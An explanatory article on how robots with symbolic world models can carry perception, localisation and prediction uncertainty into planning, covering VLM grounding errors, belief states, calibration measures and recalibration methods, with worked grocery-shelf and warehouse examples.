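# Uncertainty-aware symbolic reasoning in robots: symbolic world models, confidence estimation and conformal prediction

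## What is a symbolic world model, and why is it risky to treat its facts as certain?

A symbolic world model describes a robot's surroundings as objects, facts about those objects, and rules for how actions change the facts. A kitchen robot's model might list a carton of milk, a fridge and two shelves, record that the fridge door is open, and include the rule that putting the milk on a shelf takes up space there. A program called a planner uses the model to search for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. In many current robots, the facts come from neural networks that interpret camera images. These networks make mistakes, but a classical planner treats every fact it receives as certain.

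Robotics researchers also use "world model" to mean a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop and stores the scene as a long vector of numbers. *Bridging the Gap between Neural and Symbolic World Models for Robot Planning*, the outline of a robotics workshop, compares the two kinds of model. Neural models often need a lot of data, while symbolic models need "extensive domain engineering", meaning that someone has to write down the objects, facts and rules.

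### From camera image to action

A robot with a symbolic world model works in a cycle of sensing, grounding, planning and acting. It first collects raw data such as pixels, distances and joint angles. In grounding, it uses those data to decide whether each fact in the model holds. It then plans by searching for a sequence of actions, and acts by turning the next action into movement.

A predicate is a fact that can be true or false of particular objects, such as clear(top-shelf) or is-open(fridge). A symbolic state assigns true or false to every predicate in the model. Three predicates allow eight states, and thirty allow more than a billion.

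An action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can perform it, and effects, which are the facts it changes. The notation goes back to STRIPS, a planner that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute around 1970. If each shelf has room for one item, putting the milk on the top shelf looks like this in STRIPS style:

```
Action:         place(milk, top-shelf)
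Preconditions:  holding(milk), is-open(fridge), clear(top-shelf)
Add:            on(milk, top-shelf), hand-empty
Delete:         holding(milk), clear(top-shelf)
```

The planner checks that the current state contains all the preconditions, then removes the facts on the delete list and adds those on the add list. All other facts stay the same, so the fridge door is still open afterwards. The planner can chain such steps to work out that it should open the fridge, pick up the milk, place it and close the door, without anyone having programmed that sequence. Most planners today use a descendant of this notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a designer specifies the predicates, actions, initial state and goal.

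There is no room for doubt in any of this. Either clear(top-shelf) is in the state or it isn't.

STRIPS-style states also list only the facts that are true, and any fact missing from the list counts as false. This convention, called the closed-world assumption, keeps the list short and is harmless in a stock database where staff log every delivery. It is riskier when the facts come from a camera, since a fact may be missing because the robot found it false or because the robot never looked. The resulting error depends on how the predicate is worded, a choice the designer may hardly have noticed. With clear(top-shelf), an uninspected shelf counts as blocked and the robot leaves it alone, but with blocked(top-shelf), the same shelf counts as free.

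Objects that are out of sight also cause problems. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) describes a robot that has to bring a bowl to the sink while the bowl is hidden in a cabinet. The robot's vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that answers text questions about images, has no indication of where the bowl is. The robot keeps planning to drive to a bowl it cannot see and never finishes the task.

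Systems that join neural networks to symbols in this way are called "neuro-symbolic", and are meant to combine the networks' flexible perception with the symbols' structure and readability. Older robot planners depended on predicates that engineers wrote by hand, which sharply limited how far the planners could adapt (*Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure*, 2026). A VLM loosens that restriction because a designer can ground a new predicate by typing a question in plain English. Some systems also have the VLM write the plan. In the arrangement that matters most for symbolic world models, the VLM supplies only the predicates and a conventional planner writes the plan.

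### The grocery robot

*Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pretrained Perception* (Azran and Keren, 2026) illustrates the danger with a robot putting away groceries. The robot asks a VLM questions such as "Is the top shelf clear?" The view is poor because there is glare on the fridge handle and a bag hides part of the shelf. Suppose the VLM's output gives clear(top-shelf) a hypothetical probability of 60% and clear(bottom-shelf) 95%. The usual pipeline takes the more likely answer to each question, which is "yes" both times.

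The planner now treats the two shelves as equally safe. The bottom one is harder to reach, so a planner that saves effort will choose the top. The robot's arm swings in with the milk, hits something behind the bag and knocks a glass jar to the floor.

Nothing was wrong with the planning. The plan was correct for a fridge with an empty top shelf, and the robot was standing in front of another fridge. What makes the accident annoying is that the warning already existed inside the VLM. A VLM assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, and comparing its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" gives the 60%. The pipeline threw that number away when it kept only the word. (Whether a VLM's 60% means that it is right six times in ten is a question of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right.)

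Treating likely facts as certain gets riskier as the world model grows. If twenty facts are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all twenty are right together only about 36% of the time. Azran and Keren measured how this can affect planning, using GPT-4.1, a VLM from April 2025. In a simulated grocery-sorting task, plans that started from the single most likely state reached the goal in 70.7% of cases, against 95.0% for an idealised "oracle" run. In a harder task with stacked blocks, such plans worked in 16.7% of cases. *UniPlan* (2026), which describes a planner for mobile robots, reports a much lower failure rate of about 16%. The most common cause was the same sort of mistake, with the VLM identifying the right objects but getting their states wrong in 7.49% of all cases.

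Newer VLMs are better at this. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical and spatial problems. GPT-4.1's error rates are a poor guide to how such a model would perform. But a better network doesn't make objects hidden in a grocery bag visible to the camera.

### Belief and the kinds of uncertainty

The alternative to rounding is to keep the probabilities. A belief is a probability distribution over the symbolic states the robot might be in. If the errors about the two shelves are independent, the grocery robot's belief is:

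| Top shelf | Bottom shelf | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | 0.57 |
| clear | blocked | 0.03 |
| blocked | clear | 0.38 |
| blocked | blocked | 0.02 |

Rounding keeps the top row and drops the others, although the top row is wrong 43% of the time. A planner that has the whole table can calculate that the milk will fit on the bottom shelf in 95% of cases and on the top shelf in 60%. But each new predicate doubles the number of rows, so planning over the full table is impossible for a realistic kitchen. Azran and Keren therefore plan over a small set of the most likely states.

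A probability of 60% can also reflect very different kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise that more data cannot remove. If a gripper slips on one wet carton in fifty, engineers can estimate that rate better by counting more cartons, but they still can't predict whether it will slip on the next one. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data can remove. For example, a VLM that has seen few fridges with wire shelves would benefit from training on more pictures of such shelves.

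The boundary depends on which data the robot can get. A VLM with only one photograph cannot know what is in the space behind the bag, but for a robot that can push the bag aside, the same uncertainty is ignorance that a second look would remove. The sensible response differs between the two kinds of uncertainty. With a slippery carton, the robot can only leave a margin, for instance by keeping the carton low over the counter. When the problem is ignorance, the robot can look again or ask someone, and its engineers can collect more examples. The robot can't tell from the number 60% alone which response is right. Azran and Keren keep part of the distinction by allowing the answer NULL when an image contains too little evidence, as when the question is about a shelf behind a closed fridge door.

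The right action also depends on operational risk, which is how likely harmful outcomes are during a robot's operation, weighted by how bad they are. In its simplest form, the risk of an action is the sum of probability times loss over everything that could go wrong. Suppose that placing the milk on a blocked shelf always breaks a jar, a loss of $c$, and that reaching the bottom shelf takes extra effort, a loss of $e$. The average loss is then $0.40c$ for the top shelf and $0.05c + e$ for the bottom shelf. The bottom shelf is better when $0.35c > e$, or when a broken jar is worse than about three extra reaches. If the object behind the bag were a sponge, the top shelf would be fine with the same 60% probability of being clear. A fixed rule such as "accept any fact above 50%" would treat the top shelf as clear in both cases, because it ignores how bad a mistake would be.

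### Why keep symbols at all?

Designers keep symbols, even though dropping them would avoid the rounding problem, mainly because people can work with them. A person can read a plan before the robot carries it out and spot a step that makes no sense. Software can reject every plan that breaks a rule and check whether a goal such as on(milk, bottom-shelf) holds in the final state. Designers don't even have to write every rule themselves. For example, the planning system Fast Downward can often derive from the PDDL files that the milk cannot be on two shelves at once.

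Experiments also support this approach. *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a system that collects the facts relevant to a task and then hands them to a symbolic search. It completed 94.5–99.5% of tasks in VirtualHome and 90.3–97.8% in ALFWorld, both simulated households. Small models that worked this way were more reliable than much larger ones that had to perceive, keep track and plan all at once. Simulated households are easier than real ones, though, and have tidy lists of permitted actions. Every advantage of symbols also depends on the grounding. For example, a rule that forbids placing things on a blocked shelf protects the jar in the fridge only if the robot has noticed that the shelf is blocked.

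The rival approach trains one neural network to turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Companies now put a lot of effort into these networks, called vision-language-action models. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), for example, announced Google DeepMind's latest model in November. Nobody has to invent predicates for these models, which is an advantage with a duvet, whose possible shapes no sensible list of facts would capture. The network also doesn't have to classify a shelf as clear or not clear before it moves, so images of a half-hidden shelf can influence the motion without first being reduced to a yes or a no.

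The best evidence for this approach comes from the robot maker Figure, which in September 2026 tried its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes that the robot had never entered. The robot had to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, and it succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Without pretraining on recordings of human activity, the same system succeeded in 9% of trials, or 8% according to Fox (2026) in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*. Figure's criteria were strict. It gave no credit for a partly finished task and counted a single safety intervention by a human as failure, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The same article adds that Figure had trained the robot on these three chores elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. More data may well bring further gains. Xiaomi (2026) trained a robot model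 on 100,000 hours of manipulation recordings and found that its errors fell steadily as data and model size grew.

The jump from 9% to 56% success in strangers' homes is more than most symbolic systems can show outside a simulator. But 44% of the trials failed, and this kind of network has no list of facts that an engineer could search for the false one. Long procedures are especially difficult. Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, find that vision-language-action models handle short skills but become brittle when they must keep track of which steps are done and which depend on others. They propose adding an explicit graph of the task. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NS-VLA*, likewise gave a learned policy a plan made of simple steps, and success on a real robot rose from 40% to 60%.

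Other researchers keep separate skills and drop the vision-language-action model. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT Astra directs a humanoid by calling ready-made skills such as walking, picking and opening drawers. The robot tidied a kitchen it had not seen before. The two camps are borrowing ideas from each other. None of these designs removes the uncertainty about the top shelf, but they differ in whether they record it where someone can find it.

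### The 2026 research agenda

The broadest recent proposal for writing it down is *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, June 2026), a research agenda that contains no experiments. It draws on discussions at a programme of the AAAI conference, a large annual meeting on artificial intelligence.

Zheng and colleagues want reliability work to continue throughout a robot's life. Before deployment, they call for tests based on realistic scenarios, using symbolic rules to remove the impossible ones that language models tend to invent. They also call for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification. They would verify each part separately because verifying the whole robot at once would be intractable. Symbols are central to this plan because they describe objects and their relations, a level at which people can state requirements and check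 them. A goal like "do not harm humans" is too vague to prove anything about, and individual pixels and neural activations mean nothing to a human reader.

Once the robot is at work, its surroundings may stop matching the assumptions behind the tests and proofs. For this stage, the agenda calls for "uncertainty-aware symbolic reasoning". The symbolic world model should include the uncertainty caused by errors in perception, in the robot's estimate of its own position, and in its predictions of what people will do, so that the robot can reason about "operational risk and uncertainty rather than assuming binary correctness". The tools listed in the agenda are confidence estimation, probabilistic inference, conformal prediction (which uses a model's scores to build sets of plausible answers that contain the true one at a guaranteed rate), detection of inputs unlike the training data, and causal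 reasoning. When uncertainty becomes too high, the robot should switch to a safer option, such as operating in a restricted area or asking a human for help.

Zheng and colleagues write that these techniques "become tightly integrated" with symbolic world models, but this is better read as a goal than as a description of what they did. They do not work out how to apply a VLM's 60% confidence to a precondition that accepts only true or false, or how much risk should be enough to stop the arm.

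## How do errors in perception, localisation and prediction turn into wrong symbols?

The grocery robot's 60% for clear(top-shelf) came from a bad view of the shelf. A mobile robot can also get a fact wrong with a perfect view if it misjudges its own position or the scene changes before it arrives. In all three cases, an error in pixels or metres changes the probability that a predicate is true.

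### Errors in perception

Suppose a robot treats a shelf as clear when its detector finds nothing there. Detectors miss things, so an empty list of detections is evidence and no more. Let $q$ be the probability, before the robot looks, that something is on the shelf, and let $m$ be the share of objects that the detector misses. If the detector never reports objects that don't exist, Bayes' rule gives

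$$P(\text{clear} \mid \text{nothing detected}) = \frac{1-q}{(1-q) + qm}$$

If a shelf is occupied half the time and the detector has a miss rate of 10%, an empty detection list means the shelf is clear with probability 91%. If a bag hides part of the shelf and raises the miss rate to 40%, that probability falls to 71%, but the symbolic state is the same.

The miss rate depends on the camera's position as well as on the detector. In *Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Scene Graphs Under Perception Constraints*, Meng, Flores and colleagues (2026) had a robot choose its path partly for the views along the way. The robot detected about 36% more objects on average than with other planners that also took perception into account.

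Wrong labels add facts about things that aren't there. In *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026), the detector labelled a plastic bag as a pillow in some frames, which put a non-existent pillow on the map. A flat image can also suggest a false relation between real objects. In *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, a radio stood behind the robot's gripper, and GPT-4.1 answered that the robot was holding the book it was supposed to fetch. If the robot accepted this answer, it would go to the bookshelf without the book.

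Newer models make fewer such mistakes. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had a near-perfect F1 score when it turned goals into predicates, while the much smaller Mistral Small did far worse. (F1 combines the share of reported facts that are true with the share of true facts that are reported.) But the same tests showed that the benchmark's labels for "clear" were inconsistent across examples, a problem that a better model can't solve.

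Symbolic facts also become wrong when a robot confuses two objects. Suppose it washes mug-1, one of two identical mugs, and then loses track of them, with a 10% chance of swapping their names. The probability of clean(mug-1) falls from 100% to 90% and that of clean(mug-2) rises from zero to 10%, even though the robot can see both mugs clearly. *Linguistic Trajectory Encoding for Efficient Long-Horizon Spatial Memory in Embodied Agents* (2026) examined 100 failures of a spatial memory system and attributed 34% of them in one kind of task, and 28% in another, to tracking. The tracker sometimes swapped similar objects that passed close to each other and could lose an object that left the view for more than two seconds.

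Other facts become outdated between when the robot records them and when it uses them. In a test with 26 objects that moved while out of view, DualMap, an earlier mapping system, deleted only 10 of the old positions. The method in *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* deleted all 26 old positions and found 24 of the objects in their new places.

Many robots collect these results in a scene graph, whose nodes are objects and whose edges are relations. An edge and its two nodes form a triplet such as (milk, on, shelf), which translates directly into on(milk, shelf). *Conformal Prediction and MLLM aided Uncertainty Quantification in Scene Graph Generation* (Nag, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the noise in these graphs partly to imperfect detection, ambiguous wording and rare classes. A triplet is right only if both objects and the relation are right, so edges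 are wrong more often than nodes.

*PUF* (Yang, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an existing system, FROSS, recovered 62.5% of the objects in a collection of indoor scans but only 27.9% of the relationships. FROSS keeps only the most likely label for each object when it merges a camera frame into the graph. Relationships are also harder to recover because the camera seldom sees both objects well at once. The scans average about 245 frames, but a quarter of the object pairs appear together in fewer than ten frames, and 2.7% never appear together.

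PUF uses the same image network as FROSS but adds up each label's probability across frames instead of counting the top labels. If one frame gives an object 55% for "chair" and 45% for "table", and the next gives 10% and 90%, a vote between the top labels is a tie. The summed probabilities are 0.65 for "chair" and 1.35 for "table", so PUF chooses "table" with a probability of 67%. When a detection could belong to either of two nearby nodes, PUF divides the evidence between them according to how well each one matches. These changes raised the share of relationships recovered to 33.9%. Yang and colleagues then raised it to 46.0% by adding a prior, a table of how often each relation holds between two kinds of object in the training data. The prior therefore accounted for two thirds of the total improvement. It works well for typical arrangements, such as a curtain hanging on a wall, but helps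 less with unusual ones, such as a pan left on the floor.

Hard decisions also discard uncertainty about position. A conventional scene graph stores one position and size for each new object. Ali, Antonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Scene Graphs*, point out that this removes the distinction between an uncertain first observation and a reliable measurement, which the robot needs when deciding whether the next detection is the same object. They instead keep a distribution for each object and update it with every new view.

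Some of these errors can be detected because they make planning fail. *SCOPE* (2026) describes scene graphs, written by a language model, that often lacked attributes such as "openable". The planner then found no plan, and the system used that failure to locate and repair the gap. This only catches errors that make a task look impossible. A false clear(top-shelf) makes the task look easier, so it doesn't cause a planning failure that would reveal the error.

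### Errors in localisation

A robot's pose is its position and heading. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats localisation as maintaining a belief over possible poses instead of a single guess. Take a warehouse robot whose estimated position is 0.30 m outside the straight edge of a keep-out zone. If the error at right angles to the edge is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

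$$P(\text{outside}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $d$ is the estimated distance from the edge and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. With $\sigma = 0.15$ m, the robot is outside with probability $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%. With $\sigma = 0.30$ m, the figure is 84.1%. The estimated position hasn't moved, but the chance that the robot is inside the zone is seven times as high.

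The formula also assumes that the errors average zero. If the estimate has drifted so that the robot is on average 0.15 m closer to the zone than it estimates, then with a standard deviation of 0.15 m the true probability is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1% again, but the robot still reports 97.7%. Such drift is common. It accounted for 18% and 24% of the failures in the two kinds of task in *Linguistic Trajectory Encoding for Efficient Long-Horizon Spatial Memory in Embodied Agents*, where the system estimated its motion from video for hours at a time.

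Robots usually correct drift by sighting landmarks, but the map may show those landmarks in the wrong place. *Safe Motion Planning with Environment Uncertainty* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2023) shows that a robot that ignores this possibility can localise itself wrongly. Its method includes the landmarks' uncertainty in the pose estimate.

A heading error shifts an object's estimated position more the further away the object is. An error of 2 degrees shifts it by about 3.5 cm at 1 m and 35 cm at 10 m. The robot can therefore recognise a crate perfectly and still place it on the wrong side of a zone boundary.

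The same error reaches every object that the robot places on its map. A camera measures an object's position relative to the robot, $\mathbf{p}_{\text{robot}}$, and the robot converts it to map coordinates with its own position $\mathbf{t}$ and heading $\theta$:

$$\mathbf{p}_{\text{map}} = \mathbf{t} + R(\theta)\,\mathbf{p}_{\text{robot}}$$

Here $R(\theta)$ is a rotation. An error in $\mathbf{t}$ shifts all the objects by the same amount, and an error in $\theta$ rotates them all around the robot. If twenty crates stand near zone boundaries, one bad pose can make many of the twenty predicates wrong at once, so their probabilities can't be multiplied as if the errors were independent. Taking more pictures from the same wrong pose doesn't help, because each one repeats the error.

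Relations between neighbouring objects are less sensitive to localisation error. The milk is still on the shelf if the robot has misplaced both by the same 0.35 m. *LEXI-SG* (2026) uses this by storing each object's position relative to its room, so that correcting the room's pose moves all its objects at once. Coarse labels such as "in the kitchen" also often stay correct after the coordinates have drifted. Designers can sometimes avoid a localisation problem by choosing a predicate that doesn't depend on exact position.

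### Errors in prediction

A robot about to cross a corridor must predict the next few seconds, because no sensor can measure them. Suppose it expects a pedestrian to stay 1 m from the edge of its path. If the forecast error has a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the probability that the pedestrian enters the path is 2.3%. If the standard deviation is 1 m, the probability is 15.9%. The robot's own movement adds to the error. If the robot also strays from its path with a standard deviation of 0.30 m, independently of the pedestrian, the variances add up. The standard deviation of 0.5 m then grows to $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.58$ m, which raises the probability from 2.3% to 4.3%.

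Forecast errors grow with time. If the robot knows where the pedestrian is now but its estimate of their sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s, the standard deviation of their predicted sideways position is 0.5 m after two seconds and 1 m after four. The same pedestrian then has a 2.3% chance of being in the path at two seconds and a 15.9% chance at four. A predicate such as will-cross(pedestrian) therefore needs a time limit before it can have a single probability. Without one it is almost useless, since most people in a corridor cross it eventually, and a person who crosses ten seconds after the robot has left is no danger.

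In a STRIPS-style model, where only the robot's own actions change facts, clear(path) stays true while the robot waits, even as the pedestrian approaches. A safer predicate would specify when the path is clear, such as from second two to second four. Temporal versions of PDDL can express this because they allow conditions that must hold throughout an action.

Thomas and colleagues predict moving obstacles by estimating their current state and projecting it forward. They then compute the exact collision probability for round robots and obstacles with Gaussian errors. Many earlier methods approximated this probability. Some overestimated it so much that every route could look unsafe, and others underestimated it too much to be safe. Thomas and colleagues check the risk at each point of the route separately, because adding up the risks tends to exaggerate the total. Checking each point separately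 is reasonable, but a 2% limit at each point doesn't limit the risk of the whole trip to 2%.

The Gaussian assumption is also less accurate for the motion of people than for the motion of wheels. A pedestrian at a junction may turn left or right. A single Gaussian fitted to both options peaks straight ahead, where there may be a wall.

### What a hard threshold discards

Turning a probability into a yes or a no requires a cut-off. If the cut-off is 80%, the robot with a 97.7% probability of being outside the zone and the one with an 84.1% probability get the same symbol. The symbol doesn't show the planner that the second robot should slow down or keep further away.

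The choice of cut-off matters a great deal. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty*, Wu and Yu (2025) trained a network to read relations from images of simulated tabletops. Its F1 score was 0.28 with one fixed cut-off for all relations. Picking the best cut-off for each relation (0.5 for "on", and 0.3 for "clear" and two others) raised it to 0.68 without changing the network. However, F1 penalises a false "clear" and a missed "clear" equally, and for the grocery robot a false "clear" is far worse. With a cut-off of 0.3, the robot would call its top shelf clear even if the score for "clear" fell from 60% to 30%.

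Wu and Yu therefore use a second test before the robot acts. Predicates above 0.7 count as true, those below 0.3 count as false, and those in between count as uncertain. When a predicate is uncertain, the robot can move its camera closer or push an obstacle aside. The 60% shelf would be uncertain, so the robot would check it again. This is better than a single cut-off, though 84.1% and 97.7% both still count simply as true.

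Thresholds can also be part of a predicate's definition. Wu and Yu count one object as "on" another if it is at least 2 cm higher and within 15 cm horizontally. A thin magazine lying on another can fail this test no matter how accurately the robot measures their positions.

### Bringing pose uncertainty to the task planner

A planner that predicts how uncertain the robot's pose will be can choose a route with better landmarks. Motion planners have searched over pose beliefs for many years, and *BLT* (2026) is a recent example. *MPTP* (Thomas, Mastrogiovanni and Baglietto, 2021) uses the same information at the task level, where the robot decides which rooms to visit and in what order.

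MPTP represents the pose as a Gaussian with a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which contains the variance of each pose component and describes how the components vary together. When the task planner considers an action such as goto_region, it calls a separate program that simulates the drive and updates $\Sigma$ with an extended Kalman filter:

$$\bar{\Sigma}_{k+1} = F_k \Sigma_k F_k^{\mathsf{T}} + R_k, \qquad \Sigma_{k+1} = (I - K_k H_k)\,\bar{\Sigma}_{k+1}$$

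The first equation applies when the robot moves. $F_k$ carries old errors forward, including how a heading error becomes a sideways position error, and $R_k$ adds noise from the new movement. The second applies when the robot sees a landmark, and it shrinks the covariance. $H_k$ describes how the measurement depends on the pose, and $K_k$ sets how much weight the measurement gets. The program returns the cost of the drive and the trace of $\Sigma$, which is the sum of the variances. The task planner can use both numbers alongside its predicates.

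In one test, an automatic door 1 m wide opens only if the trace of the robot's pose covariance is below 0.75 m², which Thomas and colleagues describe as an allowance of 0.5 m for each of the three pose components. Because the covariance depends on the route, the same door can open after one sequence of actions but not after another.

The limit is loose, because with a standard deviation of 0.5 m across the doorway, the robot's centre is within the opening only 68% of the time. The trace also doesn't show the direction of the error. If all 0.75 m² of variance lay across the doorway, that probability would fall to 44%, but if it all lay along the direction of travel, the robot would be lined up almost perfectly. A limit on the probability of fitting through the door would be more useful, and the covariance matrix is enough to calculate that probability.

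Thomas and colleagues tested the planner in a simulated office where a robot had to collect documents from four cubicles. When the planner ordered the visits by distance alone, the plan scored 298.84 (lower is better) once they added a penalty for pose uncertainty. When the planner took uncertainty into account from the start, it chose a different order and scored 90.89. This comparison is biased towards the second plan, because the planner was minimising the same quantity that the score measures. The routes are better evidence. On a trip to a single cubicle, the planner chose a path past more landmarks, while a version that ignored uncertainty took the shortest path and left the robot with a less certain estimate of its position.

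Similar planners exist for objects. *TAMPAgent* (2026) represents an apple's position as a distribution, so the robot has to look at the apple before picking it up. But many symbolic methods take the robot's own pose as known. PUF assumes a known camera pose for every frame, and *Deploying Physically and Epistemically Compliant Agents by Distilling Belief-Space Task and Motion* (2026) accounts for uncertainty about the world but not for uncertainty from localisation and mapping. Even MPTP assumes that the robot always knows which landmark it is looking at. The probabilities from such methods are right only if these assumptions hold, and on real robots they sometimes don't. In tests for *Foundation-Model-Driven 3D Scene Graphs for Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a robot occasionally collided with things as it approached an object because its map had drifted.

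## Can a perception model's confidence be read as a probability?

When a VLM gives clear(top-shelf) a score of 60%, the way it calculates that score doesn't ensure that 60% of shelves with the same score are clear. Engineers have to check this against labelled examples, and the result depends partly on how they extracted the score.

### Where the number comes from

Most classifiers end with a list of raw scores called logits, one for each possible answer. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into positive numbers that add up to one:

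$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Training pushes these numbers towards the real frequencies in the training images, but they may not match the frequencies in other images. They also always add up to 100%, so a network that has only the labels "mug" and "bowl" will divide 100% between them even when the camera points at a shoe.

A VLM applies softmax to its whole vocabulary, and Azran and Keren rescale the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" so that they add up to one:

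$$\hat{p} = \frac{p_{\text{Yes}}}{p_{\text{Yes}} + p_{\text{No}}}$$

If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 48% and "No" 32%, rescaling the two to sum to 100% puts "Yes" at 60%. "Yes" also ends up at 60% if it starts at 3% and "No" at 2%, with the other 95% spread over words that don't answer the question, so the rescaled number doesn't show how much probability the two answers had in total.

The pictures used to train VLMs usually contain whatever the accompanying text is about, so there is little reason to expect a score near 50% when a question concerns an object outside the picture. Systems therefore need a third answer, such as Azran and Keren's NULL. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* compares the probabilities of "true", "false" and "null". If "null" is the most likely, the system records 50%. Otherwise it ignores "null"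 and rescales the other two.

Under this rule, a small change in the model's percentages can cause a much larger change in the recorded probability. With 41% for "true", 21% for "false" and 38% for "null", the system records 66%. If two points move from "true" to "null", it records 50%. A recorded 50% also doesn't distinguish a shelf that was out of view from one that was in view but hard to judge.

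Engineers can also sample the model's answer to the same question many times and count how often each answer appears. For a one-word answer, this only gives a rough estimate of the token probability. With 20 samples and a true value of 60%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. Repeated sampling is more useful when the model reasons in writing before it answers, because different lines of reasoning can lead to different answers. It also works when the provider doesn't reveal token probabilities. Rephrasing the question shows how much the answer depends on the wording. But consistent answers can still be wrong, for example if a VLM always mistakes a glass jar for empty space.

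An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose answers are averaged. The networks tend to agree where the training data settle the answer and may disagree elsewhere, so disagreement is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. The sign is imperfect because networks trained on the same pictures can agree on the same wrong answer. Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one.

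### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, among all the facts to which it gives probability $p$, a share $p$ are true:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{p} = p) = p$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it isn't. Few predictions have exactly the same probability, so researchers usually sort them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

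$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{freq}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Bin $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions, $\text{conf}_m$ is their average stated probability, and $\text{freq}_m$ is the share that were true. The following table shows the calculation for 1,000 hypothetical answers to "Is this shelf clear?"

| Stated probability | Answers | Average stated | Actually clear | Gap | Weighted gap |
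|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 300 | 8% | 12% | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 20–40% | 100 | 30% | 35% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 40–60% | 100 | 50% | 45% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 60–80% | 150 | 70% | 56% | 0.14 | 0.021 |
| 80–100% | 350 | 94% | 82% | 0.12 | 0.042 |

The ECE is 0.085, so the stated probabilities are off by 8.5 percentage points on average. The bottom row contributes half of that. It is also the most dangerous row, because a planner is likely to act on a fact stated with 94% confidence without checking it again, and nearly one in five of these shelves is blocked. Like F1, ECE weights errors in either direction equally.

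Errors can also cancel out within a bin. For example, a model might give 70% confidence that each shelf in a bin is clear, where half the shelves are wire and half are glass. If 90% of the wire shelves and 50% of the glass ones are actually clear, then 70% are clear overall and the gap for the bin is zero.

A model can have a low ECE without using any information from its images. In the table, 487 of the 1,000 shelves are clear, so a model that answered 48.7% every time would have an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore report other measures alongside ECE. The Brier score is the average of $(\hat{p} - Y)^2$, so lower is better, and the constant answer would score 0.25. Negative log-likelihood is similar but penalises confident mistakes more heavily. AUROC measures only ranking, as the probability that a randomly chosen true fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is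 no better than guessing.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Platt scaling corrects the stated probabilities with a curve that has two adjustable numbers:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Engineers fit $a$ and $b$ to labelled examples kept out of training. A value of $a$ below 1 pulls the probabilities towards 50%, and $b$ moves them all up or down. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one adjustable number, $T$, before the softmax. For a yes-or-no question, it is the same as Platt scaling with $a = 1/T$ and $b = 0$. With $T = 2$, 95% becomes 81% and 60% becomes 55%. A score of 50% never moves, so temperature scaling can't correct a model that leans towards "yes" even when it is unsure, which Platt scaling can do by changing $b$.

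When $a$ is positive, both methods keep the scores in the same order. Suppose a model gives a blocked shelf an 80% probability of being clear and gives a clear shelf 60%. The numbers may change, but the blocked shelf will still score higher, so any cut-off that accepts the clear shelf will also accept the blocked one. If the model's ranking contains no information, the best fit is $a = 0$, which gives every shelf the same probability. That probability is well calibrated, but it can't be used to tell clear shelves from blocked ones.

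When there are more than two possible answers, temperature scaling keeps them in the same order for each image, so a wrong top answer stays on top. Engineers can also fit a separate curve for each predicate. This can change how `is-open` facts rank against `clear` facts, but reordering two `clear` facts takes new information, such as another view of the shelf, or a better network.

### How well calibrated are predicate probabilities?

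Wu and Yu checked about 10,000 predictions from their network for simulated tabletops. The ECE was 0.073, the worst bin was off by 0.142, and the Brier score was 0.089. Yet the F1 score for "on" was only 0.52. Most pairs of objects aren't stacked, so a network can keep its average error low by getting many easy negatives right. In Wu and Yu's example scenes, about a fifth of the possible relations are true. Always answering 20% would give a Brier score of about 0.16 on such scenes, so the network seems to have learned something. But a single ECE for all relations is weak evidence that its confidence in "on" is well calibrated.

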